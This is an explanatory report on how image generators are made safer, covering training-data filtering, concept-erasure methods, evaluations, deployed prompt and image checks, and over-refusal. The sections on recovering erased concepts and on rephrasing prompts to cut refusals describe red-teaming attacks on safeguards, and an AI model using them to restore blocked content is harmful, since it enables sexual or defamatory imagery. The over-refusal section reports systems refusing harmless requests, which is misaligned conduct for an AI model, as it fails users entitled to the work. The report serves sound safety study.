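Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the pictures its developer left out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured how much filtering slows this kind of retraining in language models. Models trained on filtered text resisted retraining more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. They resisted it for up to 10,000 training steps, which is not very many by the paper's own account. According to the paper, the bigger obstacle will probably be finding good data on dangerous subjects. That obstacle is much smaller for someone who wants to restore nudity to an image generator, because nude pictures are easy to find.

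Further training can unintentionally weaken the protection that filtering provides. Friedrich and colleagues trained their models further on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, possibly because it became better at generating images in general. It remained safer than the others, but by a smaller margin.

Stable Diffusion 2 shows what users did with a filtered open-weight model. Stability AI released it in November 2022 after removing adult pictures from the training data. Many users complained, and one called the change "censorship", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, later counted modified versions on Civitai, where people share models as well as pictures:

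| Original model | Versions tagged as sexual or otherwise explicit | Explicit versions per ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Searches for explicit pictures similarly returned 128 hits for Stable Diffusion 2 and at least 179,000 for version 1. These counts exaggerate the effect of filtering, because people hardly used version 2 for anything. The ratios imply only about 930 ordinary versions for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with about 76,000 for Stable Diffusion 1. The explicit share still fell by about half, from a third of all versions to a sixth.

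Users could have retrained the filtered model, but most seem to have chosen a different one. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the later figures that Stability AI went back to training on explicit pictures with SDXL. Stability AI doesn't say in SDXL's technical report whether it did. A lawyer in a separate class action against xAI and Stability AI accuses Stability AI of dropping its safeguards to win users back. The company told NPR that it is "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety isn't a top priority.

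### Training only on licensed pictures

A developer can also build a dataset only from pictures it has permission to use. In the model card for its generator, Getty Images (2026) says that it or its partners own or license every training picture, and that none came from web scraping or another generator. The people shown have signed releases where necessary. Getty shares revenue with the contributors and offers customers legal indemnity. A library with a record of each picture's source should also contain far less abuse material than the open web.

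In assembling their 103.8 million pictures, Aubin and colleagues removed 2.4 million that came from stock-photo sites, including Getty's, but say explicitly that this does not amount to legal clearance.

Licensing doesn't solve the other problems, though. Getty still blocks some prompts and generated pictures, and warns that its model can merge features into offensive depictions of people. Getty also acknowledges in the card that the licensed pictures show some occupations with an unbalanced mix of genders and ethnicities. The generator includes a language model, SmolLM3, and an image encoder from Alibaba's Wan 2.2, and the card does not identify the training data for either.

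## Removing unwanted concepts from a trained model

Retraining a generator on better-filtered data costs too much to repeat for every new complaint, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete its external filters. Developers therefore use concept removal, most often to stop a trained model from depicting nudity or celebrities or imitating an artist's style.

Many users of open-weight models want to generate the content that concept removal is meant to block. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) cites a count of 40.6 million images on Civitai, in which the share flagged as sexual or otherwise explicit rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

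### Training the model to turn away

Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023, and most later methods still compare themselves with it. It needs no pictures, only a short description $c$ of the concept, such as "nudity". A program uses the model to produce a half-finished noisy picture $x_t$ for that description. A frozen copy of the original model, $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$, then predicts the noise in it twice, once with the description and once without. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) sets out the method, training moves the edited model's prediction towards this target:

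$$\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c) - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\big]$$

The bracket is the direction in which the description shifts the picture, and $\eta$ sets how strongly to push the opposite way. Suppose that at one grid point the frozen model predicts 0.30 without the description and 0.50 with it. At $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.10. When someone uses the model, guidance widens the gap between the original and edited versions. At $w = 2$, the original would use 0.90 at that point and the edited one −0.30.

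ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which connect words to regions of the picture, and suits erasing artists' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits erasing things that can appear without being named, such as nudity. ESD-u is riskier, since *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that it can badly degrade everything else the model draws. *CRCE* (2025) criticises both versions for not protecting related concepts. The training target specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw instead.

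### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

A cross-attention layer multiplies each word's vector by one matrix to get a "key" and by another to get a "value". The better a region of the picture matches a word's key, the more of that word's value flows into the region. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes these two matrices directly, without any training. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, it makes the layer respond to "Van Gogh" as it used to respond to "art". *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the aim as steering the edited concepts to chosen outputs while keeping the others as they were. For a matrix that was $W_0$ before the edit, this means minimising

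$$\sum_{i \in \text{remove}} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{keep}} \|W c_j - W_0 c_j\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W_0\|^2$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are word vectors, $v_i^*$ is the output that should replace the old one, and $\lambda$ discourages large changes. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, which takes about two seconds to compute.

The formula also shows why removing one concept changes similar ones. Suppose there is one word to remove, no words on the "keep" list, and all vectors have length 1. The removed word's output then moves $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way to its new value. Any other word's output moves in the same direction by that amount times the word's similarity to the removed word. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), the removed word's output moves 67%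 of the full distance, and the output of a word with a similarity of 0.8 moves 53% of that full distance. The developer can protect the similar word by adding it to the "keep" list, but must identify it beforehand.

MACE, designed to remove many concepts at once, combines this kind of edit with training. It trains a small add-on for each concept, using a segmentation model to find where the concept appears in sample pictures, and then merges the add-ons.

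### Steering while the picture forms

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), also from 2023, leaves the weights alone. At every denoising step the sampler makes a third prediction, for a fixed description of unsafe content, and subtracts its pull. In simplified form, with $\tilde\varepsilon$ for the usual guided prediction and $s$ for the strength of the push,

$$\tilde\varepsilon_{\text{safe}} = \tilde\varepsilon - s\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c_{\text{unsafe}}) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big]$$

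Generation takes about 1.5 times as long because the model makes three predictions instead of two. A company can change the unsafe description in a minute, but someone running the model at home can leave the extra term out.

### How researchers measure success

Researchers check whether a concept is gone by generating pictures from prompts that used to produce it and using a detector to count how many still show it. They measure general damage by generating pictures from harmless COCO captions, using FID for image quality and CLIPScore for fit to the prompt. Damage to related concepts needs a separate test. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles, ESD removed the target style 98.6% of the time, but a classifier then recognised the other styles in only 81.0% of pictures. CA, a gentler method, raised that figure to 96.0% but removed the target style only 60.8% of the time.

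To test nudity removal, most papers use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts from real users published by the developers of SLD. It covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of the prompts do not ask for anything unsafe. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) includes sample prompts for nudity removal, one of which describes its subject as "fully clothed" and another of which asks for an assassin striking a victim. Such prompts are a fair test of whether a generator adds nudity that nobody requested, but they reveal much less about how it responds to direct requests for nudity.

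The usual count of exposed body parts also includes feet, bellies and armpits, which changes how methods rank. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) reports that a detector called NudeNet found 810 exposed body parts in the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for I2P, but 375 of those were feet, bellies and armpits. By the full count, ESD (133) looks much better than the strongest setting of SLD (220). Without feet, bellies and armpits, SLD does slightly better, with 59 to ESD's 65.

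NudeNet also raises false alarms on newer models. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested FLUX.1-dev on a set of adversarial prompts called MMA. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the resulting pictures, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety, rated only 11.5% of them as sexual or nude. Many of the people NudeNet flagged after concept removal were wearing clothes.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. For ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with MMA prompts, Zheng and colleagues report that 59% of pictures are unsafe, Farashah and colleagues report 46%, Kim and colleagues 30%, and Han and Li about 4%. Different detectors, thresholds and versions of ESD probably account for most of this spread, which is larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

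A removal method can also score well by breaking the generator. When Farashah and colleagues used ESD to remove celebrities, only 66% to 74% of the pictures contained a detectable face, and a picture without a face counts as a success.

### Recent methods

ForceForget uses reinforcement learning. The model generates pictures for four blunt prompts such as "nudity", and a classifier rewards harmless pictures and penalises pornographic ones twice as heavily. That reward alone would favour any harmless picture, even an irrelevant one, so Han and Li add another. A captioning model describes each picture, a program deletes the sexual words, and the reward is higher if the picture matches the edited caption. For example, "A nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair", so the model learns to keep the woman and her hair. A second term rewards resemblance to a photo of a clothed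 person.

The count of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 810 to 38, or from 435 to 10 when feet, bellies and armpits are excluded. Training and testing used different classifiers, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to exploit the reward classifier's errors. The model still drew recognisable celebrities 90.7% of the time, but its FID on COCO worsened from 19.6 to 26.7.

Kim and colleagues' method, PAIR, trains the model on what to draw instead. An image editor adds clothes to the person in each nude picture and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. Training then uses ESD's formula, but with the frozen model's prediction for the clothed version in place of its unprompted prediction. SafetyDPO also pairs safe and unsafe pictures, but trains on them as preferences. With 1,000 pairs, PAIR reduced Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of unsafe pictures from 51% to 2.7%, compared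 with 8.0% for ESD. With only 100 pairs, the share fell to 6.7%.

PAIR is also meant to preserve the layout of the original picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it scored only slightly higher than ESD in structural similarity (75.1 against 74.6), and on SDXL it scored lower (85.3 against 89.1). Even so, people who compared pictures from four methods chose PAIR's 49% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance.

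TEA changes only the text encoder. Farashah and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.3 Instant, write 50 prompts that describe nudity and five harmless counterparts for each. A small network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors for the two kinds of prompt, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second loss term keeps the vectors for harmless prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds, compared with 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, an earlier method that also works on the text encoder.

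The reasoning behind TEA is a bound:

$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d$$

Here $R$ is the probability that a prompt of each kind produces the unwanted concept, and $d$ measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of vector, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If the vectors are indistinguishable, the image network cannot treat them differently. The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt used to compute $d$, so it may not cover an attacker's unusual prompt.

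TEA edits the encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. Farashah and colleagues moved encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev without further training, which shows that the edit can transfer between models. But a user can undo the removal by putting the original encoder back, so for an open-weight model TEA is hardly more durable than a filter.

OPSD-Erase, from November 2026, starts from a mismatch between training and use. Older methods train on noisy pictures from the original model, or on none. Once edited, the model takes different denoising paths and reaches noisy pictures on which nobody trained it. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the current model generate, and correct it at every point it reaches. If $\mu$ is the next, slightly cleaner picture that a model would produce, training minimises

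$$\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c_{\text{unsafe}}) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c_{\text{safe}})\big\|^2$$

along the current model's own path. The edited model learns to respond to the unsafe prompt as the frozen one responds to a safe prompt. Harmless prompts, for which both models get the same text, keep the rest of its behaviour in place.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Z-Image, a flow-matching model that handles Chinese prompts. When they removed all seven I2P categories from Z-Image, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 12.2% to 4.1%, and the GenEval score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 61.2 to 55.2. Their adaptation of ESD cut unsafe pictures to 1.3%, but its GenEval score was only 14.5.

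The OPSD-Erase paper used Chinese prompts only in its tests on everyday objects. After training with OPSD-Erase on 1,000 English prompts to draw dogs instead of cats, Z-Image drew a cat for about 0.5% of newly worded prompts, half of which were Chinese. With the adapted ESD, cats appeared in 14% of pictures when the prompts resembled the training ones and in 52% when the wording was new. The result is encouraging for OPSD-Erase, but it may not carry over to sexual content, which has far more slang and euphemism.

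### How much rests on one old model

Kim and colleagues call Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, the standard for evaluation in this field. Three of the recent methods also have results on newer generators:

| Method | Test | Generator | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | I2P prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51% | 2.7% |
| | | SDXL | 30% | 12% |
| | | FLUX.1-dev | 37% | 5.7% |
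| TEA | Adversarial prompts, average of three sets | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.6% | 1.1% |
| | | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 42.8% | 7.5% |
| | | FLUX.1-dev | 66.2% | 24.5% |
| OPSD-Erase | I2P prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 34.7% | 0.5% |
| | | Z-Image | 10.6% | 1.1% |

Every method removed a smaller share of unsafe pictures on the newer generators. NudeNet's false alarms inflate TEA's figures for FLUX, but LlavaGuard still flagged 16.5% of the pictures from one adversarial set as unsafe. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone probably make concept removal look more effective than it would be on a current model.

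Han and Li say that part of ForceForget cannot be applied directly to FLUX, whose layers handle text differently. Such obstacles may be temporary. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of that model's flow-matching sampler, but Kim and colleagues have since used ESD on FLUX and cut the share of unsafe images from 37% to 9.3%.

### Is the concept gone?

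A low score on fixed prompts only shows that those prompts no longer produce the erased concept. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, automated the search for prompts that still do. One agent proposes a way of testing the edited model, another criticises the proposal, and a third writes and runs the code. The agents repeat this for ten rounds, using the results of each round to guide the next.

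Xue and colleagues used ESD to remove ten concepts, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The agents recovered the removed concept in 51% of the pictures they generated, compared with 13% for prompts that GPT-5 wrote in a single attempt and 38% for requests that only alluded to the concept. The agents' success varied widely by concept. They recovered Van Gogh's style in 90% of their pictures and nudity in 67%, but Superman in only 17%. For dogs and aeroplanes, the allusions worked better than the agents did.

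With other removal methods, the share of the agents' strategies that recovered the concept at least once in ten pictures ranged from 34% for MACE to 68% for a method called SPM, with UCE at 57%. One success in ten is a lenient standard, and the test did not include TEA, PAIR or OPSD-Erase. With the same ESD training, the share was 32.5% on SDXL, about half the 68% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xue and colleagues take this to mean that ESD removed the concepts more thoroughly on SDXL. That seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that ESD left more nudity on SDXL, though most of the agents' ten concepts had nothing to do with nudity.

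Attackers with access to the weights can recover removed concepts even more effectively. After Farashah and colleagues removed ten celebrities, an attack that optimises prompts against the edited model brought them back in 92% of attempts when the removal method was ESD, 76% with UCE and 4% with TEA. According to *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), DUO and STEREO, two methods built to resist such attacks, are generally the hardest to break but significantly damage other concepts.

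One explanation for these recoveries is that the edit blocks only the usual route to the knowledge, which remains in the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that redirect the prompt's influence from methods that make the model less likely to produce the concept at all. *TINA+* (2026) tested for remaining knowledge without using text, by checking whether an edited model could still follow a denoising path to a picture of the concept. Across twelve removal methods, it concluded that the edits often cut the link from words to pictures but left the visual knowledge in place.

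Zheng and colleagues offer another explanation, that the training was incomplete. They followed each edited model along its own denoising path and measured how far each step was from the safe one. For CA, which trains on a fixed set of the original model's pictures, the error grew as the path moved away from those pictures. UCE and SPM had substantial errors throughout, and OPSD-Erase had small ones. Xue and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. When they increased ESD's training from 100 epochs to 500, the share of successful strategies fell from 69% to 39%.

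These explanations are compatible, and prompt tests can't tell them apart. For example, TEA's image network keeps everything it learned, yet attacks on it succeed only about 1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. OPSD-Erase's low rates could mean that the model has lost the concept or that it reliably draws something else. Zheng and colleagues tested only text prompts, and warn that editing tools or uploaded pictures might recover the removed concepts. Han and Li found that this happens with older methods. When they gave a clean picture to a model edited with RECE, a refinement of UCE, and asked for nudity, about 40% of the results were nude.

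A text-free test on OPSD-Erase would be informative if researchers also ran it on a generator that had never seen the concept. A flexible enough search can steer almost any generator to almost any picture, and *TINA+* warns that unrealistic denoising paths can give false signs of knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues' models, trained with and without unsafe pictures, could supply the comparison. Researchers could also train an edited model and a filtered one on the same few pictures of a harmless removed concept and see which learns it faster. The concept was probably gone if the edited model needs as many pictures as the filtered one, and probably still in the weights if it needs only a handful.

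## Checks on prompts and images in deployed products

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse a request before generating the image or withhold the finished image. These checks work even if the generator can still produce everything its developers tried to remove, and the company can change them without retraining it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a ChatGPT user uploads a photograph of a neighbour and types "show her leaving the bank in handcuffs". In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy and refuses it if it breaks the policy. (Images 2.0, from April 2026, used purpose-built text classifiers for this step.) The words alone could describe a scene from a film, so this request may well pass.

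The request then reaches what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which is trained to reason about policies and the intent behind a prompt. It examines the text and the photograph together. Each is harmless alone, but together they amount to a request for a fabricated picture of a real woman under arrest. If the safety model detects this, generation never starts. Otherwise, the generator makes the picture, and the safety model checks it before the user sees it. Pictures that pass carry metadata about their origin and an invisible watermark.

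The checker for early versions of Stable Diffusion was much simpler. As Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, describe it, the program compares the finished picture's CLIP vector with stored vectors for unsafe concepts, most of them sexual. Write $f(x)$ for the picture's vector, $u_i$ for the vector of concept $i$ and $\tau_i$ for a threshold. The checker masks the picture if, for any concept,

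$$\cos\big(f(x), u_i\big) > \tau_i$$

An image checker that ignores the prompt cannot distinguish a film still from an image made to smear someone. Cheng and colleagues attached such a checker to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and tested it with 1,785 harmful prompts. It blocked 3.0% of the resulting images overall and 16.5% of those from sexual prompts. For about four fifths of all the prompts, the generator produced an image that passed the checker and that at least two of three vision-language models classified as harmful.

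### Why recall fell and outcomes didn't

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to see how the layers interact. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to elicit forbidden pictures and generated a picture from each. A grading model judged every picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the picture broke the rules. OpenAI then tested separately whether each check would have caught the violating pictures. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts through it again to get a larger sample.

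| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the finished picture | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
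| Safe outcomes, as a share of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In instant mode the prompt check added 60 catches to those of the image check, so having both was worthwhile. The combined recall is the 96.1%. In thinking mode it was only 87.5%, which looks like a serious decline until we work out how many violating pictures would have reached a user:

$$\text{share shown} = \text{share violating} \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

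That is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%, in instant mode, and 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.84%, in thinking mode.

Thinking mode produces fewer images that violate policy because its reasoning model first turns adversarial requests into safe ones. OpenAI calls this approach "safe completions". For example, a request for a picture of a stabbing might produce a picture of a tense argument instead.

OpenAI doesn't explain why recall fell, but the likely reason is that the reasoning model already handles the blatant requests that the checks would have caught, leaving them a smaller and harder set. The prompt check's recall fell furthest, which is what we would expect if most of the remaining pictures came from prompts that look innocent.

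The same figures contain a less comfortable result. Per 10,000 prompts, thinking mode cut the number of violating pictures that the checks would catch from about 2,114 to 585, but the number they would miss only from 87 to 84. If the checks had kept their 96.1% recall, about 26 would have got through. The reasoning model and the checks seem to stop largely the same requests, so adding the one to the other improved the final outcome very little on this test. (The counts are small, and repeated prompts make the 58 misses less informative than 58 separate failures, so a moderate benefit could be hidden in the noise.)

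All of this depends on the grader's accuracy, because a violating picture that the grader misses counts as safe. A grader and a monitor built by the same company may well miss the same violations.

### The September results

For Images 2.5, OpenAI used a new format and ran the older generator on the same test. These are the results for the model it calls Sunburst, with the older model's failures in the last column:

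| Kind of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
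| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, including fabricated pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

A second new model, Flare, showed an unsafe picture for 1.41% of the prompts. The one-third drop from 1.64% to 1.09% isn't statistically significant, and neither is the difference in any single category. Some of the category percentages represent only a few unsafe pictures. The extremism percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, which would make the older model's 2.56% a single picture. The sexual content percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with four failures for the older model and one for the new one.

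Nearly nine in ten sexual prompts ended in a block, while most prompts in every other category produced a picture that the grader considered safe. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a hateful or violent request usually has a similar but harmless version, while a request for pornography doesn't. Or detectors for nudity may be better than those for other content, and so block more.

The difference between April's 0.87% and September's 1.09% doesn't show that the product got worse. Images 2.0 itself scored 1.64% in September, so the test or its grading must have changed. We also can't calculate recall from the September table, because "blocked" includes prompts that the system refused before generating anything, and nobody knows how many of them would have led to a violating picture.

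### What a company's own test leaves out

OpenAI warns in both reports that its adversarial prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. Most users don't make such requests, so the share of ChatGPT's pictures that violate policy should be far below 1%. We can't estimate the number of harmful pictures from either rate without knowing how many people try to make them. Some people will also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real failures probably cluster on particular prompts, so a user's chances would depend on finding one of them.

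The company also decides which harms to test for. A forged bank letter would pass a detector for gore or nudity. *FVH-Bench* (2026) collects requests for images like this, which are harmful because of how they can be used. Eleven generators refused an average of 2.45% of these requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, and also followed the prompts most closely when it complied. A system can therefore do very well on tests for violence and sexual content while producing almost every requested fake of this kind.

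Google and Microsoft disclose less than OpenAI, whose tests have obvious limits but come with published figures that outsiders can dispute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists six kinds of forbidden content, the types of testing and the mitigations, from dataset filtering to safety filters on the product. It gives sixteen Elo scores for picture quality, each with a margin of error, but no rate of violations or blocks. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes rounds of red-teaming in eight harm categories, with repairs and retesting in between. It reports that the number of findings "decreased significantly" and that most of the remaining ones took moderate to high effort to reproduce, but gives no counts.

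### When the photograph is the problem

Editing makes checks harder, because an instruction such as "improve the quality" can be harmless for one photograph and not for another. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well four systems handle this. They paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures from UnsafeBench with the same nine instructions, so any difference in treatment had to come from the pictures. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three reduced risk, for instance by blurring sensitive details, and three asked the system to add or emphasize unsafe content.

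| System | Blocked harmful instructions | Blocked neutral edits of unsafe pictures | Blocked harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit through Alibaba's interface | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, run locally | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Harmless edits" here means neutral edits of safe pictures and risk-reducing edits of any picture.

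The two American systems responded mainly to the wording of the instruction. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones, so the picture made almost no difference. GPT Image 1 Mini refused every request that used one particular harmful instruction but allowed a third of those that used another, although a separate moderation model had scored the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that single words such as "inappropriate" trigger refusals.

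Sexual pictures were the exception, with GPT Image 1 Mini allowing 14.8% of edits to unsafe pictures and 60.4% of edits to safe ones. In the hate category, it allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones. Classifiers for nudity have been in use for over a decade, and Yang and colleagues take the result for sexual pictures as evidence that checks on uploaded pictures are feasible where someone has done the work of building them.

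Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it's debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph, since the photograph already exists and a journalist may need it. Refusing edits that reduce risk is harder to defend, yet Gemini and GPT Image 1 Mini each refused about a fifth of the requests to blur or soften an unsafe picture. Images 2.5 analyzes text and uploaded images together to handle cases where the two have to be considered together, but Yang and colleagues' study covers older and smaller models, so it can't show how well that analysis works.

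The two Qwen rows come from the same underlying model, so everything that Alibaba's service blocked, it blocked through the software around the model.

### Refusing harmless requests

A system that refused every prompt would get a perfect score on both of OpenAI's tests for Images 2.0 and 2.5. Judging a filter therefore also requires measuring over-refusal, the blocking of requests that the rules allow, and neither report includes that measurement.

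Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark for over-refusal. A language model wrote prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in Minecraft. It then wrote harmful counterparts for a smaller set of these prompts. Human reviewers confirmed that more than 92% of the prompts labelled harmless in each category were harmless.

| System | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts | Safe outcomes for harmful prompts |
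|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Across systems and broad types of harm, safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898. However, DALL·E 3, when used through its API, was both safer and less prone to over-refusal than Imagen 3 or FLUX, which suggests that those two could improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. The difference between the two rows for DALL·E 3 probably reflects stricter settings in ChatGPT, so much of a product's over-refusal may result from product decisions.

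The systems sometimes refused harmless prompts and accepted harmful ones. In the category of illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. One system refused a prompt for a video-game scene about smuggling heroin but accepted one for a realistic image of people in a warehouse plotting smuggling routes on a map.

These rates overstate what ordinary users experience, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. The systems are also old, and results on newer ones differ widely. When Dai and colleagues ran their stereotype tests, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of all requests and 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of all requests. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts every time, including one about Bangladesh's social environment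 toward women. GPT Image 2 also refuses some harmless requests. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, it refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

Refusals can also be uneven. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) covers requests to transform pictures according to identity. It reports more refusals for prompts with the word "gay" than for prompts with "straight", and more for requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities than for those involving Black or white ones. GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with exactly the same request, which annoys honest users and helps dishonest ones who retry.

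OpenAI did publish false-block rates for Sora 2, its former video generator. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the checks stop 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category, and wrongly block 0.9% to 5.4% of acceptable ones. Most blocks can still be mistakes, as with filters on training data. If one in a hundred self-harm requests breaks the rules, the 5.4% rate for that category means the checks would block about 535 good requests for every 100 bad ones. The true number of mistakes is probably lower, since OpenAI drew its test prompts from adversarial red-teaming and everyday requests should be easier to clear.

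Rewriting prompts can reduce refusals. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusals dropped from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Safe completion can also change what the user asked for. A user who wanted a battle scene might get soldiers resting in a field, and the refusal rate would not count this as a failure.

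*InGuard* (2026) describes a system that blocks the worst requests, rewrites risky ones to produce safe pictures that keep the original intent, and lets the rest through while checking the compressed picture partway through denoising. If it finds a problem there, it can stop with at least half the steps still to run. On five open-weight generators, InGuard kept outcomes safe 97.9% to 98.8% of the time, a rate similar to or higher than an external filter's, and disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less.

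### Drawing dangerous instructions

Generators can now write legible text and draw accurate diagrams, so a picture can contain a protocol that a chatbot would refuse to type out. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI gave it prompts for infographics and similar pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert examined the results and judged a limited number of them accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI decided to apply the safeguards it uses for models with "high" biological capability, the level at which its framework calls for extra protection.

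The safety reasoning model therefore checks every upload and every output against a biological-risk policy written for pictures. OpenAI tested the model on 772 pictures from this risk category and reports recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text systems, but gives neither figure. Other models and human reviewers search past conversations for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the accounts involved.

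For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests from language models. The generator had to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. In April, OpenAI had set cybersecurity aside on the grounds that image models can't create and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. Neither new model reached the "high" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. This makes sense because a clear diagram could help a novice even if the model that drew it does poorly in an exam. The September test measures whether the model can answer questions correctly, while the expert in April judged whether a picture could help someone working in a laboratory.

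### Likeness and consent in Sora 2

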